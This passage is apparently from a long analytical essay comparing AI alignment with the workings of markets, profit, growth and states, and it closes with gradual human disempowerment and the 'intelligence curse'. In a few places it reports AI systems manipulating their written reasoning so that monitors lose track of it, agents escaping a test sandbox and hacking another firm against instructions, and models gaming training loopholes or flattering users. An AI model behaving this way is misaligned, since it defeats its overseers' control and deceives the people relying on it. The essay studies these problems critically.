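The last two requirements correspond to two failures of regulation that Stross complains about, lag and capture. The European Union's rule on website cookies, for example, took effect in 2011, when companies already had other ways to track people. Capture happens when an industry gains influence over its own regulator. The mathematics therefore makes the speed and independence of regulators very important, but it doesn't show that an economy run for profit must end in disaster.

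### Do companies have goals?

Kuipers argues that a company can be an agent distinct from its members, against the objection that this is only a metaphor because companies consist of people with many goals. His example is Apple, which forced out its founder Steve Jobs in 1985. He argues that this could not have happened if the company and its most powerful member had been the same agent. He accepts that a tiny company may be indistinguishable from its founders.

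Apple's ousting of Steve Jobs shows that a company can act against its most powerful member, but not that the company had a goal of its own, since a group of managers and directors may just have won an argument. Apple also took Jobs back in 1997 and changed enormously under him, which suggests that individuals matter more than Kuipers allows.

Chiang's better reply is that the people who run companies are presumably capable of insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. Alexander makes a similar point about Facebook in his response to Chiang, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). Its employees know that people enjoy meaningful relationships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Both arguments require only that managers who act on their conscience tend to lose money or their jobs, not that companies have minds.

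The claim that companies have a *single* goal is harder to defend. Stross concedes that they have several, including expansion and whatever the person in charge wants. His argument from revenue shows only that a company must earn enough to survive, not that it must earn as much as possible. A clothing maker with a 1% margin has almost no choice, but a company with a monopoly can spend its surplus on safety research or a bigger headquarters. Kuipers reviews American court cases and concludes that directors may consider workers, customers and the environment, provided they can justify it by shareholders' long-term interests.

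"Profit maximiser" is therefore an approximation that fits some AI companies better than others. It is most accurate for companies that face fierce competition or have large bills to pay.

### Profit as a measure of service

Defenders of markets can accept that companies seek profit but deny that this goal is misaligned. A company usually makes money by selling people things they want, so profit roughly measures how well it serves them. This is Adam Smith's "invisible hand", and Alexander agrees with much of it. In his example, a coffee plantation competing with others still has to grow coffee that people like and offer jobs that people will take.

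A company can profit without serving its customers well. If the plantation finds a pesticide that raises its yield but slowly makes customers ill, it will gain from using it until somebody notices. Profit also gives more weight to what rich people want. Suppose 1,000 poor people would each pay $2 for a pill that could save their lives, and ten rich people would each pay $500 for a cure for baldness. The baldness cure would bring in $5,000 and the life-saving pill $2,000, so a company that followed prices would choose the baldness cure. Carissimo and Korecki build this weighting into their model by equating an agent's power with its capital. They also note that prices influence what people want, so a market cannot simply reflect preferences that already existed.

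The market's record is the best evidence against this view. Even the LessWrong essay that calls technological capitalism misaligned describes it as "aligned-ish", because living standards and life expectancy have risen. A critic can fairly reply that the town in the example also got richer at first, but the same reply could be made to any record of success. To show that an economy has passed its peak, the critic needs evidence about particular uncounted goods, such as the climate, and about whether people would gain by giving up some income to protect them, which curves cannot supply.

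The critic also needs an alternative that does better. In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, the economic historian DeLong (2025) extends the comparison with AI to bureaucracies, which also run on abstract rules and can seriously harm the people subject to them. He mentions that the United States used body counts to measure progress in the Vietnam War. Body counts were a proxy, and the army that pursued them was not trying to make a profit. If ministries can be misaligned optimisers too, replacing companies with them may only change the proxy.

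### Aligned with its owners

A socialist might object that the economy does what its owners want, so it isn't misaligned, and that other people suffer because they don't own it. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, it has direct alignment without social alignment, like a recommendation model whose operator learns that it increases polarisation and keeps running it.

Kuipers doubts that even the owners are in control. He argues that "increasing shareholder value" really means increasing the company's assets, and so its power, because the company would be in danger if all its shareholders tried to cash out. This seems overstated, since companies pay dividends and buy back shares, and a shareholder who wants money can usually sell to somebody else.

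A better excuse for the owners is that they can be trapped too. Suppose 100 people each own a factory. Polluting earns an owner an extra $1 million, but each polluting factory costs every one of the 100 owners $20,000. Each owner does better by polluting, whatever the others do. But when they all pollute, each gains $1 million and loses $2 million. They would all be richer if someone stopped them all from polluting, even though each factory is run exactly as its owner chooses.

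If the costs fell only on people living downwind, however, the owners would have no complaint and the socialist would be right. Both kinds of harm exist, and they require different political responses. Owners who are trapped may welcome a rule that binds them all, but owners who profit at other people's expense will lobby against it.

### What the comparison implies about AI models

Chiang uses the comparison partly to dismiss fears of superintelligent AI. He accepts that the people who express these fears are sincere, but thinks they are imagining a machine that uses their own business methods. Alexander replies that a resemblance between two things doesn't show that one of them is unreal. Stars resemble fusion power plants, for example, but that doesn't make fusion power impossible. He also points out that people such as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the theory of AI risk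 before Silicon Valley took it up.

Alexander is right about this, and Chiang's own account of companies makes Chiang's position harder to defend. Chiang suggests that a superintelligent AI ought to realise that covering the planet in strawberries is in nobody's interest. But he also says that companies are full of people who could realise such things, and that this makes little difference because nothing rewards them for acting on it. If knowing what humans value isn't enough to make a company act on it, it may not be enough for an AI system either.

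The comparison does not show that AI systems will behave like companies. A company depends on employees who can refuse an order, leak a document or resign, and it usually acts slowly enough for a court to intervene. An AI system may have none of these checks, so the long experience of living with companies offers limited reassurance. A model's goals depend on what its developers reward during training and on the instructions it receives afterwards, so it does not inherit a company's profit motive just because the company built it to make money. A profit-seeking company could train a model to be scrupulously honest if honesty sold well, and a charity could mistakenly train one on a bad proxy for its goal.

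## The view that profit and growth are the real alignment problem

Many socialists dislike the idea that capitalism is a machine nobody controls, because it excuses the owners. The socialist writer Blakeley (2026), in *We didn't choose AI. Capital did*, notes that the big technology companies have made $1 trillion of capital investments since the AI boom began, almost all of it in data centres and the chips and energy they need. The same money could have built houses or paid for new drugs. In her view capital planned the boom, so the boom is little evidence of what the public wanted. *Why We Fear AI*, a book by Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, uses the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants some brooms to carry water and then can't stop them. We can't seem to stop our coal mines and refineries either, but unlike the brooms, they run only because people go to work in them.

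Post-growth economists are more concerned with growth itself than with who owns companies. Profit and growth don't always go together. The Soviet Union pursued growth without private profit, and a family bakery can make a profit for fifty years without growing. Frontier AI companies need both to satisfy their investors, so critiques of profit and critiques of growth often sound alike when applied to AI.

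### Couldry's argument

Nick Couldry, a media scholar at the London School of Economics, makes the socialist case in Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026). He starts by accepting the technical warnings. In September 2026, OpenAI's safety officer, David Robinson, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned because they no longer believed that their companies took the danger to humanity seriously. The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a blog post that AI systems may soon be able to improve themselves without human direction, which he calls recursive self-improvement. He also reported that one of developers' main ways to check on a model, reading the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer (its chain of thought), was becoming less reliable as models got better at manipulating that reasoning.

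Couldry thinks this is reason enough to stop developing such models. Pachocki proposed only to "pace" self-improvement, which he said "is the only way to remain at the AI frontier". So the people building the technology say they may lose control of it but continue for competitive reasons. Couldry concludes that misalignment is inevitable when societies develop very powerful computation almost exclusively for corporate profit, national economic competition and abstract efficiency, all of which he considers economic ends.

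Pachocki's post is good evidence that competition influences decisions about safety, because critics usually have to guess at a company's motives and here the company's chief scientist stated one. The word "inevitable" needs much more support. Couldry mentions that OpenAI withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, three weeks after the post. He doubts that a company would show the same restraint just before selling shares worth a fortune, and he may be right, but competition evidently doesn't always override safety. His list of economic ends also includes competition between nations, so "capitalism" would be a poor name for the problem, since a state laboratory racing a foreign rival would have it too.

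Other socialists reject Couldry's starting point. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), dismisses the extinction warnings as marketing. Leigh Phillips replies in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) that past false alarms don't rule out a real danger. Phillips agrees that many predicted catastrophes never came, such as tiny robots turning the planet into "grey goo". But he thinks the left should look at new evidence, including an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company, despite explicit instructions to stay off the web.

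### How commercial AI preys on people

Couldry calls commercial AI "predatory". The most dramatic example is the threat to human survival, but a more familiar one is that companies train their models on almost everything people have written, drawn or recorded. He compares this to colonialism, in which one group takes another's resources and treats them as free. Theories of online surveillance don't quite cover this practice, because it doesn't require spying. If a songwriter chooses to publish a song online, a company can still use it to train a model that competes with her.

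Companies go on to capture people's thinking. *Fighting the Colonial Extractivism of Artificial Intelligence* (Bruns, 2025), a set of notes on a keynote Couldry gave in Bremen, records the argument that people who use a chatbot also train it, because the ways they ask questions and revise their ideas become data. They may also lose the skills they hand over. Workers have to keep correcting substandard output, and universities lose some of their authority to decide what counts as knowledge. Couldry's *Predatory AI* (2026) also warns of growing "cognitive dependence" on business products, with particular attention to work, schools and the arts.

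Some of these harms depend on profit more than others. The songwriter's complaint is mostly about permission and payment, so a law that made companies pay her would make it much smaller, even if the model stayed exactly the same. Dependence on chatbots is harder to blame on companies, since a pupil who copies an essay from a free, state-owned chatbot learns as little as one who copies it from ChatGPT. But a company that charges for use has less reason to build a chatbot that makes the pupil try first.

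### Capitalism without workers

*Inhuman Power*, a 2019 book by Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff, gives a Marxist account of where this might lead. Marx used the term "general conditions of production" for things like roads and telegraphs that businesses of every kind rely on. The book suggests that AI could become one of these conditions, a "means of cognition" supplied like electricity, and that whoever owned it could then charge every other business for using it.

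The book also takes on an older question in Marxism, which is whether capitalism can do without workers. Marx held that only human labour creates new value, while machines just pass on what they cost. He calculated the rate of profit as

*s* / (*c* + *v*)

where *c* is spending on machines and materials, *v* is spending on wages, and *s* is the surplus, the value that workers create beyond their wages. Suppose an industry spends 80 on machines and 20 on wages, and its workers create a surplus of 20. Its rate of profit is 20%. It then automates, so that it spends 95 on machines and 5 on wages. If each worker still creates a surplus equal to her wage, the surplus is now 5 and the rate of profit is 5%. The first company to automate gains, because it can sell at the old price with lower costs, but the industry as a whole loses. Some Marxists find this reassuring, since it implies that capitalism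 would ruin itself by replacing everyone.

Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff argue that human labour is special in Marx's account because people can learn almost any task and carry out a plan. If an artificial general intelligence could do the same, it might create value too, and capital would no longer need human workers. They treat Land's inhuman capitalism as a real possibility and want to prevent it.

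Most economists reject Marx's theory of value, but the worry about workers doesn't depend on it. An employer has a reason to use a machine if it does the same work for less money. The book is more useful as a reply to other Marxists, who can no longer assume on theoretical grounds that capital will always need people.

### Alignment research as product development

If profit shapes AI, it probably also shapes AI safety research. In *The Artificiality of Alignment*, the computer scientist Dai argues that the financial incentives of AI companies often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". She mainly criticizes the training method that made ChatGPT polite.

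The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with a model that can answer questions but might also swear at the user. The model writes two answers, and a human rater picks the better one. In a variant that Anthropic used for its model Claude, another AI system does the picking. After many such choices, the developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict which answer a rater would pick. A common formula gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

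P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

where *r* is the score that the preference model gives each answer. The developers then train the original model to write answers with high scores.

Suppose ten raters compare two replies to a man who wants to leave his job and become a magician. Seven prefer the gentle reply and three prefer the blunt one. The scores that best fit these choices put the gentle reply ahead by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If the developers only maximise the score, the model will be gentle with everybody, including the three in ten people who want bluntness. In practice, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, which weakens this effect. But the formula doesn't account for whether the man can do magic, so the gentle reply gets the higher score even if it is false.

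Dai remarks that companies were collecting this kind of feedback in focus groups long ago. She objects that OpenAI and Anthropic chose the values of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, which suit a chatbot that has to sell, and then took a rough average of how raters understood them. She also objects that the training may change how a model sounds more than what it can do or how it represents the world. She asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name started with M. One model named her Mei Ling and the other Mei Chen, and both made her shy and studious, repeating a stereotype even though they had learned to avoid slurs.

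She doesn't want companies to stop this research, she doesn't think money is the researchers' only motive, and she acknowledges that many researchers who fear extinction share her criticisms. But she finds it "a bit too coincidental" that the main research directions are so useful for building products.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) quote Dai's charge and examine what researchers mean by "values". Several of the team work at Google or Google DeepMind, so this is partly criticism from inside the industry. They began with four much-cited papers on training models from preferences, collected 576 later papers citing them, and kept the 94 that were about value alignment. Two people read each paper and answered thirteen questions about it. Of the 94 papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them,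 and 91% did not identify a specific group whose values the model should follow.

The second figure is partly a product of the sample, since many papers that cite work on training from preferences are themselves about preferences. The readers also disagreed fairly often. They agreed about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values at all, and scored only 0.25 on a stricter measure of agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The broad finding that these researchers seldom discuss whose values they mean probably still holds. But none of the thirteen questions concerned who paid for the research or whether it helped to sell anything, so the study can't show that profit caused the neglect. To test that, someone could compare papers from companies with papers from universities that took no company money and used no company data.

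Dai's charge fits work on tone, helpfulness and refusing embarrassing requests, because a company would do most of this work even if it had never heard of alignment. The charge partly fits work on keeping AI agents within their instructions. Customers will pay for an agent that doesn't delete their files, but the same work may also help prevent much worse harm.

The charge doesn't fit research that reveals problems with a company's own product. OpenAI gains little commercially from reporting that it can no longer trust its models' written reasoning. Researchers at the British government's AI institute, who according to Couldry found other evidence of the latest model's misbehaviour, weren't selling a model. The charge also doesn't fit the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "scientist AI" that explains the world and never acts in it, since that would mean giving up the agents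 that companies most want to sell.

### The economic alignment problem

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make the post-growth case in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. Post-growth economists think rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth because economic activity uses energy and materials, extra income does little for people whose needs are already met, and growth rates in rich countries are falling anyway. The paper argues that if the economy is not aligned with human wellbeing and the environment, we can hardly expect AI built within it to be. It divides this economic alignment problem into five parts.

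The first is the speed of AI progress. They estimate that the difficulty of the tasks AI models can complete doubles about every seven months, which means it rises more than a thousandfold in six years. They conclude that models would then be over 1,000 times as capable. This is imprecise, because they measure difficulty by how long a task takes a human professional. A thousandfold increase would take a model from one-hour tasks to 1,000-hour tasks, or about half a year of full-time work. That would still be an enormous change, and governments that expect steady progress may react too late.

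The second part is that technology develops without constraint. AI can spread through the whole economy, replace mental work, make decisions and perhaps improve itself. O'Neill and colleagues think effective accelerationism is influencing AI development, and they object to the movement's faith in markets even more than to its faith in technology. They describe the movement as a plan to manage 21st-century technology with an 18th-century economic system.

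The third concerns growth and the environment. Forecasts of AI's effect on GDP range from a few per cent over a decade to explosive growth, largely because economists and AI researchers disagree about whether machines will soon match people at nearly everything. If growth does explode, better technology may not protect the environment, because of the rebound effect. For example, if a data centre halves the energy it needs per query, queries become cheaper and people make more of them. If they make three times as many, total energy use rises by half.

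The fourth is inequality and employment. O'Neill and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who expects rich people to use AI to replace workers and says, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system." They add that poorer countries already supply much of the raw material and low-paid data work, while a few companies in rich countries keep most of the value.

The last concern is meaning. In a comparison of 417 occupations, the jobs most open to automation according to 2013 data tended to be the least satisfying. With 2023 estimates, which account for language models, the pattern weakens or even reverses, and teachers, therapists and senior executives now appear exposed. However, exposure means only that AI could do some of a job's tasks, and a teacher might be delighted to hand over marking.

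Most of this is about social alignment, specifically how AI that works as intended could damage the climate or leave people poor and without purpose. O'Neill and colleagues also claim that by developing general AI in an economy devoted to endless growth, "we would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". This claim is weak because a model doesn't inherit the economy's goal any more than it inherits its developer's profit motive. A growth economy might influence which tasks developers choose for training, and managers might tell a finished model to increase sales, but those are different mechanisms and each needs its own evidence.

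### Enough instead of as much as possible

O'Neill and colleagues would replace optimising with *satisficing*, which means meeting several needs at once without pushing any of them to an extreme. In the earlier example of a town with a budget of 10, welfare peaked at 4.47 with an even split between consumer goods and clean air, and a machine that counted only consumer goods cut it to 3.16. If the town instead tells the machine to provide at least 4 units of each, the most uneven split allowed is 6 and 4, which still gives 4.45. Satisficing helps even if the town forgets to mention clean air, because a machine told to provide 4 units of consumer goods can stop there and leave 6 for clean air.

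But a limited goal does not guarantee limited behaviour. Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips could never be quite certain it had made them, so it might keep acquiring resources to count them again. The town's machine also has to stop once it is fairly sure it has met its goal.

Designers also choose whether a machine satisfices (accepts a good enough result), so a post-growth government could still build a hospital scheduler that minimises waiting times regardless of the harm this causes.

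### A superintelligence that serves markets perfectly

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, argues that the economy could be the problem even if engineers completely solved technical alignment. Pueyo asks what would happen if superintelligent AI arrived in a world where governments exist mainly to support markets.

He assumes that companies grow mostly by reinvesting what they earn, so that in the long run the economy favours those that keep the most. Leaving out some detail, the earnings that companies keep are

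*RE* = *F*(*R*, *L*, *K*) − *wL* − (*i* + *δ*)*K* − *g*

Here *F* is what companies produce from natural resources *R*, labour *L* and capital *K*. From this they subtract wages at rate *w*, payments to investors at rate *i*, wear and tear on equipment at rate *δ*, and net taxes *g*. Wages, payments to investors and taxes are also how people get money out of companies, so competition pushes companies to reduce the payments that people live on.

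Pueyo thinks most workers would lose their jobs or earn just enough to survive. AI would replace senior managers too, because it would make better decisions. He claims that owners would fare no better. Suppose two companies each have $100 million of capital and earn 20% a year on it after wages and taxes. One pays half its earnings to shareholders and grows by 10% a year. The other has no shareholders, so it reinvests everything and grows by 20%. After 20 years the first company has $673 million and the second has $3.8 billion, or 85% of the total. Eventually nearly all production would belong to companies that pay nobody. They would sell mostly to each other, and growth would serve no purpose.

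This resembles Land's picture of machines that grow in order to grow, except that Pueyo regards it as a disaster. He still finds some hope in it, because rich people would have as much to lose as everyone else, whereas they can usually protect themselves from pollution or poverty. Some of them might therefore support a different economy.

However, the example doesn't show that owning a shrinking share of the economy makes anyone poorer. The slower company's shareholders receive $10 million in the first year and $61 million in the twentieth, even as their share shrinks. Bostrom made a similar argument about everybody else, that if GDP became astronomically large, even a minute share of it would be a fortune. Pueyo answers that this depends on prices. A woman who earns $100 can buy 100 meals at $1 each. If her income rises to $1,000, but companies that want the same land and energy bid the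 price of a meal up to $20, she can buy only 50. He mentions that biofuels contributed to recent famines in roughly this way, by competing with food. So the danger depends on whether machines need the same things as people, and on whether the supply of those things can grow.

It's also unclear where the ownerless companies would come from, since somebody has to put up the first $100 million and expect nothing back. Pueyo suggests that companies could own one another, or persuade people to invest for reasons other than money. If ownerless companies did appear, governments could tax them, though Pueyo doubts that governments would still be able to. He compares people living off the profits of more intelligent companies to parasites, which hosts tend to get rid of as they evolve. But the law protects investors, and retired people already live for decades on the profits of companies they don't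 run or understand.

The ownerless company in the thought experiment is technically a non-profit. O'Neill and colleagues suggest turning AI companies into non-profits with a social purpose and collective ownership, but a non-profit that has to outgrow its rivals could become as indifferent to people as any other company. Pueyo recognises that changing a company's legal form would not be enough, and wants to change which companies succeed, for example by steering customers and governments towards those that pay well and use few resources.

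### Faults of the technology and faults of the market

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier object to treating all of this as one problem. In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, they describe mixing up facts and falling for stupid tricks as technological problems with the models. They see incentives as the issue in who pays for the electricity, who bears the environmental damage and whether publishers get anything for their work. They think societies can make technological and political choices independently of each other.

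Their best evidence is that AI developers elsewhere have made different choices. The technology doesn't require developers to retrain models constantly at the largest possible scale, or to run them on every web search. Chinese developers make smaller, cheaper models and give them away. Swiss public institutions have trained the model Apertus on licensed data, using hydropower. So having AI doesn't require taking content or using much of the energy it now uses, which supports Couldry on both points. Apertus is not a frontier model, though, so it doesn't show that a public institution could build the most capable systems in the same way.

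Some faults are hard to classify as either technical or commercial. Sanders and Schneier count flattery among the technological problems, but they attribute it to developers' choice to train models that please users. Both descriptions can be right. Raters like flattery, so preference training will produce some of it even when the developer has no profit motive, and a company that earns more from flattered users has less reason to remove it.

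Their distinction also helps with Couldry's argument. A model that hides its reasoning has a technological fault, while the decision to continue developing it to keep up with rivals is economic or political. Couldry attributes both to the same cause, but abolishing profit would affect them differently. It would remove one reason to continue, but it would make the model's reasoning easier to read only if developers used the time they gained to solve that problem.

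### Would a different economy race less?

States can race each other and ignore externalities without capitalism. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet it built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads to keep up with the United States, and its planners diverted so much water to grow cotton that most of the Aral Sea dried up. China is a less clear case, because its government steers AI development but private companies do much of the work.

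A socialist could answer that the Soviet Union was racing a capitalist country, so it doesn't tell us what a socialist world would do. That's true, but a single government today would have rivals whatever it did at home. O'Neill and colleagues cite former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, who compares letting a start-up build superintelligence to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. The comparison supports public control, but governments controlled the atomic bomb and still raced each other. O'Neill and colleagues therefore also suggest an international laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Such a laboratory would reduce racing only if the main rivals joined it.

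Another objection is that growth pays for welfare. Suppose a country has three workers for every pensioner, each worker earns $100 a day, and each pensioner receives $30. Each worker pays $10 and keeps $90. When the population ages and there are only two workers per pensioner, each pays $15 and keeps $85. But if wages have meanwhile risen to $120, each worker keeps $105, which is more than before, and has less reason to object to paying for pensions. Without growth, a government that wants to help one group must take more from another, and voters often refuse.

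Post-growth economists reply that a rich country could redistribute what it already has, and that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have enough. The second claim is doubtful, because the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers looked in 2013 for an income above which reported wellbeing stopped rising with income and didn't find one. Each extra dollar does seem to matter less to a rich person than to a poor one, which is a good argument for redistribution but a weaker one for giving up growth. Growth from AI may still not pay for pensions, though. If the profits go to companies that employ few people and pay little tax, GDP can rise without increasing the money available for pensions.

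### Would public ownership stop models from gaming their training?

The hardest objection for both critiques is that a model may learn to cheat no matter who owns it. If a tax office with no profit motive trained its own chatbot by rewarding it for each case it closed, the chatbot could soon learn to close cases without solving them. Closed cases are a bad proxy for solved ones, and a commercial chatbot trained the same way would probably learn to do the same. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* criticizes socialists, from the left, for tending to treat technology as "a neutral kit" that they can drop into better institutions later. A socialist government that took over today's models and training methods would also take over their faults.

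Ownership could still matter in at least three ways. A company in a hurry may choose cruder measures, train harder on them, or release a model it knows to be faulty. A public laboratory might be more careful, or it might also be rushed, for example because a minister has promised a launch before an election.

To separate these effects, researchers could give several training teams the same starting model, computing budget and tasks. Some tasks would contain a loophole, such as a programming test whose answers the model can edit. Half the teams, chosen at random, would earn bonuses for early release and projected sales, and the other half for fixing faults, with each fix confirmed by independent examiners. The examiners would measure how often each model used similar loopholes in tasks the teams had never seen, once after the first round of training and again after the teams learned about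 the problem.

Suppose the models in both groups cheated on 12% of the tasks at first. If the rate later fell to 3% in both groups, ownership would seem fairly unimportant, at least for faults of this kind. If it fell to 3% in the second group but only to 9% among the teams paid for speed and sales, the pursuit of profit would be letting the fault persist rather than creating it. If the models from the teams paid for speed and sales had instead cheated more from the start, the critics would have their strongest evidence, because commercial pressure would be changing what the models learn.

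Bonuses are only a stand-in for ownership, so researchers would also need to compare real public, non-profit and commercial developers whose models were about equally capable. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Testing Apertus against the best commercial models wouldn't isolate the effect of ownership, since a less capable model may cheat less simply because it is worse at finding loopholes. Even with thousands of test questions, the comparison would include only one public developer, whose results might reflect its staff or methods more than its ownership.

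## The view that people lose influence once the economy stops needing them

Some researchers think people could lose control of their societies even if developers learned to train models that never cheated and always did what their operators wanted. In "Gradual Disempowerment", a paper from January 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well mainly because they couldn't run without people's labour, spending and consent. If AI systems take over most of these roles, the institutions may keep running while people's wishes count for less and less.

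People could lose their influence without becoming poor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a possible future in which people remain numerous, prosperous and formally in charge, but have no meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and no realistic way to regain it. This differs from ordinary delegation, in which people keep the power to change the rules.

### From the economy to culture and the state

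Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace people in most occupations, including management, so that people lose their say both as workers and as customers. Something similar can happen when a container port automates. Dockers can strike for better pay because ships can't unload without them, but once automated cranes do the work, a strike no longer holds up the ships. The dockers also have less to spend, so local shops have less reason to stock what they want.

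Culture has also depended on people. Until now, beliefs that left their followers too ill or too few to work tended to die out with them. That limit weakens if machines produce most stories, news and companionship. For example, machines could create and spread a fashion for having no children without becoming weaker themselves.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. This gives people some power even under a dictator. In Romania in December 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu's government fell when the army changed sides, which obedient drones would not have done.

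A loss in one of these areas can speed up losses in the others. The port's owners can spend some of their savings on lobbying for laws that make automation easier, and on persuading the public that keeping human dockers is sentimental. Easier automation then lowers wages, which leaves workers with less money to support a union or a newspaper that might oppose the owners. Feedback can also preserve workers' influence, since workers with money and votes can use each to defend the other. But on this view, cheap machine labour keeps reducing that influence.

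All of this can happen while the port's AI system does what the managers ask and the ministry's system does what the ministry asks. A manager may be sorry about the dockers, but if she keeps them, she may lose ships to a cheaper port. Nobody has to intend the outcome, as in the view of the market as an optimiser. Every system could have direct alignment while the whole arrangement lacked social alignment.

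### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful people and organisations look after everyone else for two reasons. Ordinary people bring in taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power by voting or threatening to revolt. The "intelligence curse" is the loss of incentives to invest in people once the powerful have machines that can do the same work.

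The name refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that relies on oil revenue has a financial reason to build wells and a road to the harbour, but less reason to build schools, because better-educated citizens add little to its income.

But oil states differ greatly. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, kept the same autocrat for decades, and later earned slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences partly by the threats rulers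 face, since a ruler who fears a revolt may buy support with hospitals and schools. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overlooks these differences when it states that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record.

Norway did better still. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen. It was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service when it found the oil. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), whom Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. UCLA Luskin's *Can Norway Keep Its Democratic Edge Amid Rising Inequality?* (2025) reports that Norwegian democratic accountability remains very high, although inequality is rising and trust in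 institutions is falling.

So the comparison supports a narrower warning, that AI revenue is most dangerous where institutions are already weak. Drago and Laine think AI will be worse than oil, and their reasons partly answer this point. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, and they still need people to run the wells and protect them. AI keeps improving and could do those jobs too. It could also help a government detect and defeat a revolt, which would remove the threat that led Oman to provide good hospitals. Other countries might still be able to follow Norway's example, but only if they have strong institutions before the money arrives.

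### When wages stop paying for the state

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The curse would be taking hold if states came to depend on AI companies as heavily as Saudi Arabia depends on oil, which provides 75% of its revenue.

An example shows how this could happen without any change in tax law. A country has a national income of 100. It taxes wages at 25% and income from capital, such as profits and rents, at 15%. Automation then cuts labour's share of income from 60% to 10%.

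| | Labour earns 60 | Labour earns 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | 15 | 2.5 |
| Tax on capital income | 6 | 13.5 |
| Total revenue | 21 | 16 |
| Wages' part of revenue | 71% | 16% |

The government has lost nearly a quarter of its revenue, and its incentives have changed even more. Suppose spending 1 on schools raises wages by 10%, and spending 1 on power lines for data centres raises capital income by 10%. Before automation, the school spending brings in 1.5 in extra tax and the power lines 0.6. Afterwards, the school spending brings in 0.25 and the power lines 1.35. A finance minister who cared only about revenue would now build the power lines and let the schools decline.

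The government could replace the lost revenue fairly easily. If automation raises national income to 132, the government again collects about 21. Without any growth, it could collect the same amount by taxing capital income at just under 21%. But neither change restores the government's financial reason to build schools, because wages would still supply only 16% of revenue in the first case and 12% in the second.

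The example leaves out taxes on spending, which people pay whether their money comes from wages, shares or benefits. Counting them would make shareholders more valuable to the government than the table shows. It would make much less difference for people who live on benefits, because they pay these taxes with money the government gave them.

Real tax systems, like the one in the example, tax labour more heavily than capital. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) estimate that the 27 European Union countries tax labour at 37.0% and capital at 19.6%. Labour receives about 52% of the income, so these rates imply that wages supply roughly two thirds of the revenue from the two taxes. They then model a modest increase in automation, with machines taking over another 5% of all tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services. The economy grows by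 12%, but the government's deficit widens by nearly 1% of the economy's output if public services expand as people want them to. If services stay at their old level, the deficit shrinks by 1.5%.

These effects are manageable, and far smaller than those of a fall from 60 to 10. Bastani and colleagues assume in their main scenario that investors supply as much capital as companies want at a constant price, so wages rise even as labour's share falls. If the amount of capital is fixed, wages fall. People could therefore get richer for years while the government depends on them less and less, which would make the problem easy to overlook.

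The example also assumes that the country can tax the owners of the machines. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country undergoing automation. In that model, the lasting gains go to foreign owners of AI as licence fees, and taxes on companies, robots or computing largely miss these fees. A country that imports its AI might therefore collect much less than 16.

### Can votes and law hold?

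*How to Count AIs* (2026) replies that governments care about more than revenue. Pensioners cost the state a lot of money and produce little it can tax, yet politicians court them because they vote. The paper is defending its proposal for legal entities, called A-corps, through which AI systems could come to control a large part of the economy. Even then, it argues, people would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

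Pensioners are good evidence that people can keep political influence after they stop working. But they live among workers, many of whom are their children and expect to retire one day. They also rely on officials and police officers to carry out the result of an election. Until now, these have been people, who could refuse to help a government that ignored the result. If machines do these jobs, the influence of a vote will depend on what the machines are instructed to do.

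Formal authority can outlast real power. Britain's tax office still collects money in the name of His Majesty, who has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. But British kings lost their power through open conflict. Parliament's side fought a civil war and beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. The monarchy's history is better evidence that the powerful lose control in a fight than that they lose it gradually without noticing.

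### Honest advisers and the few who own the machines

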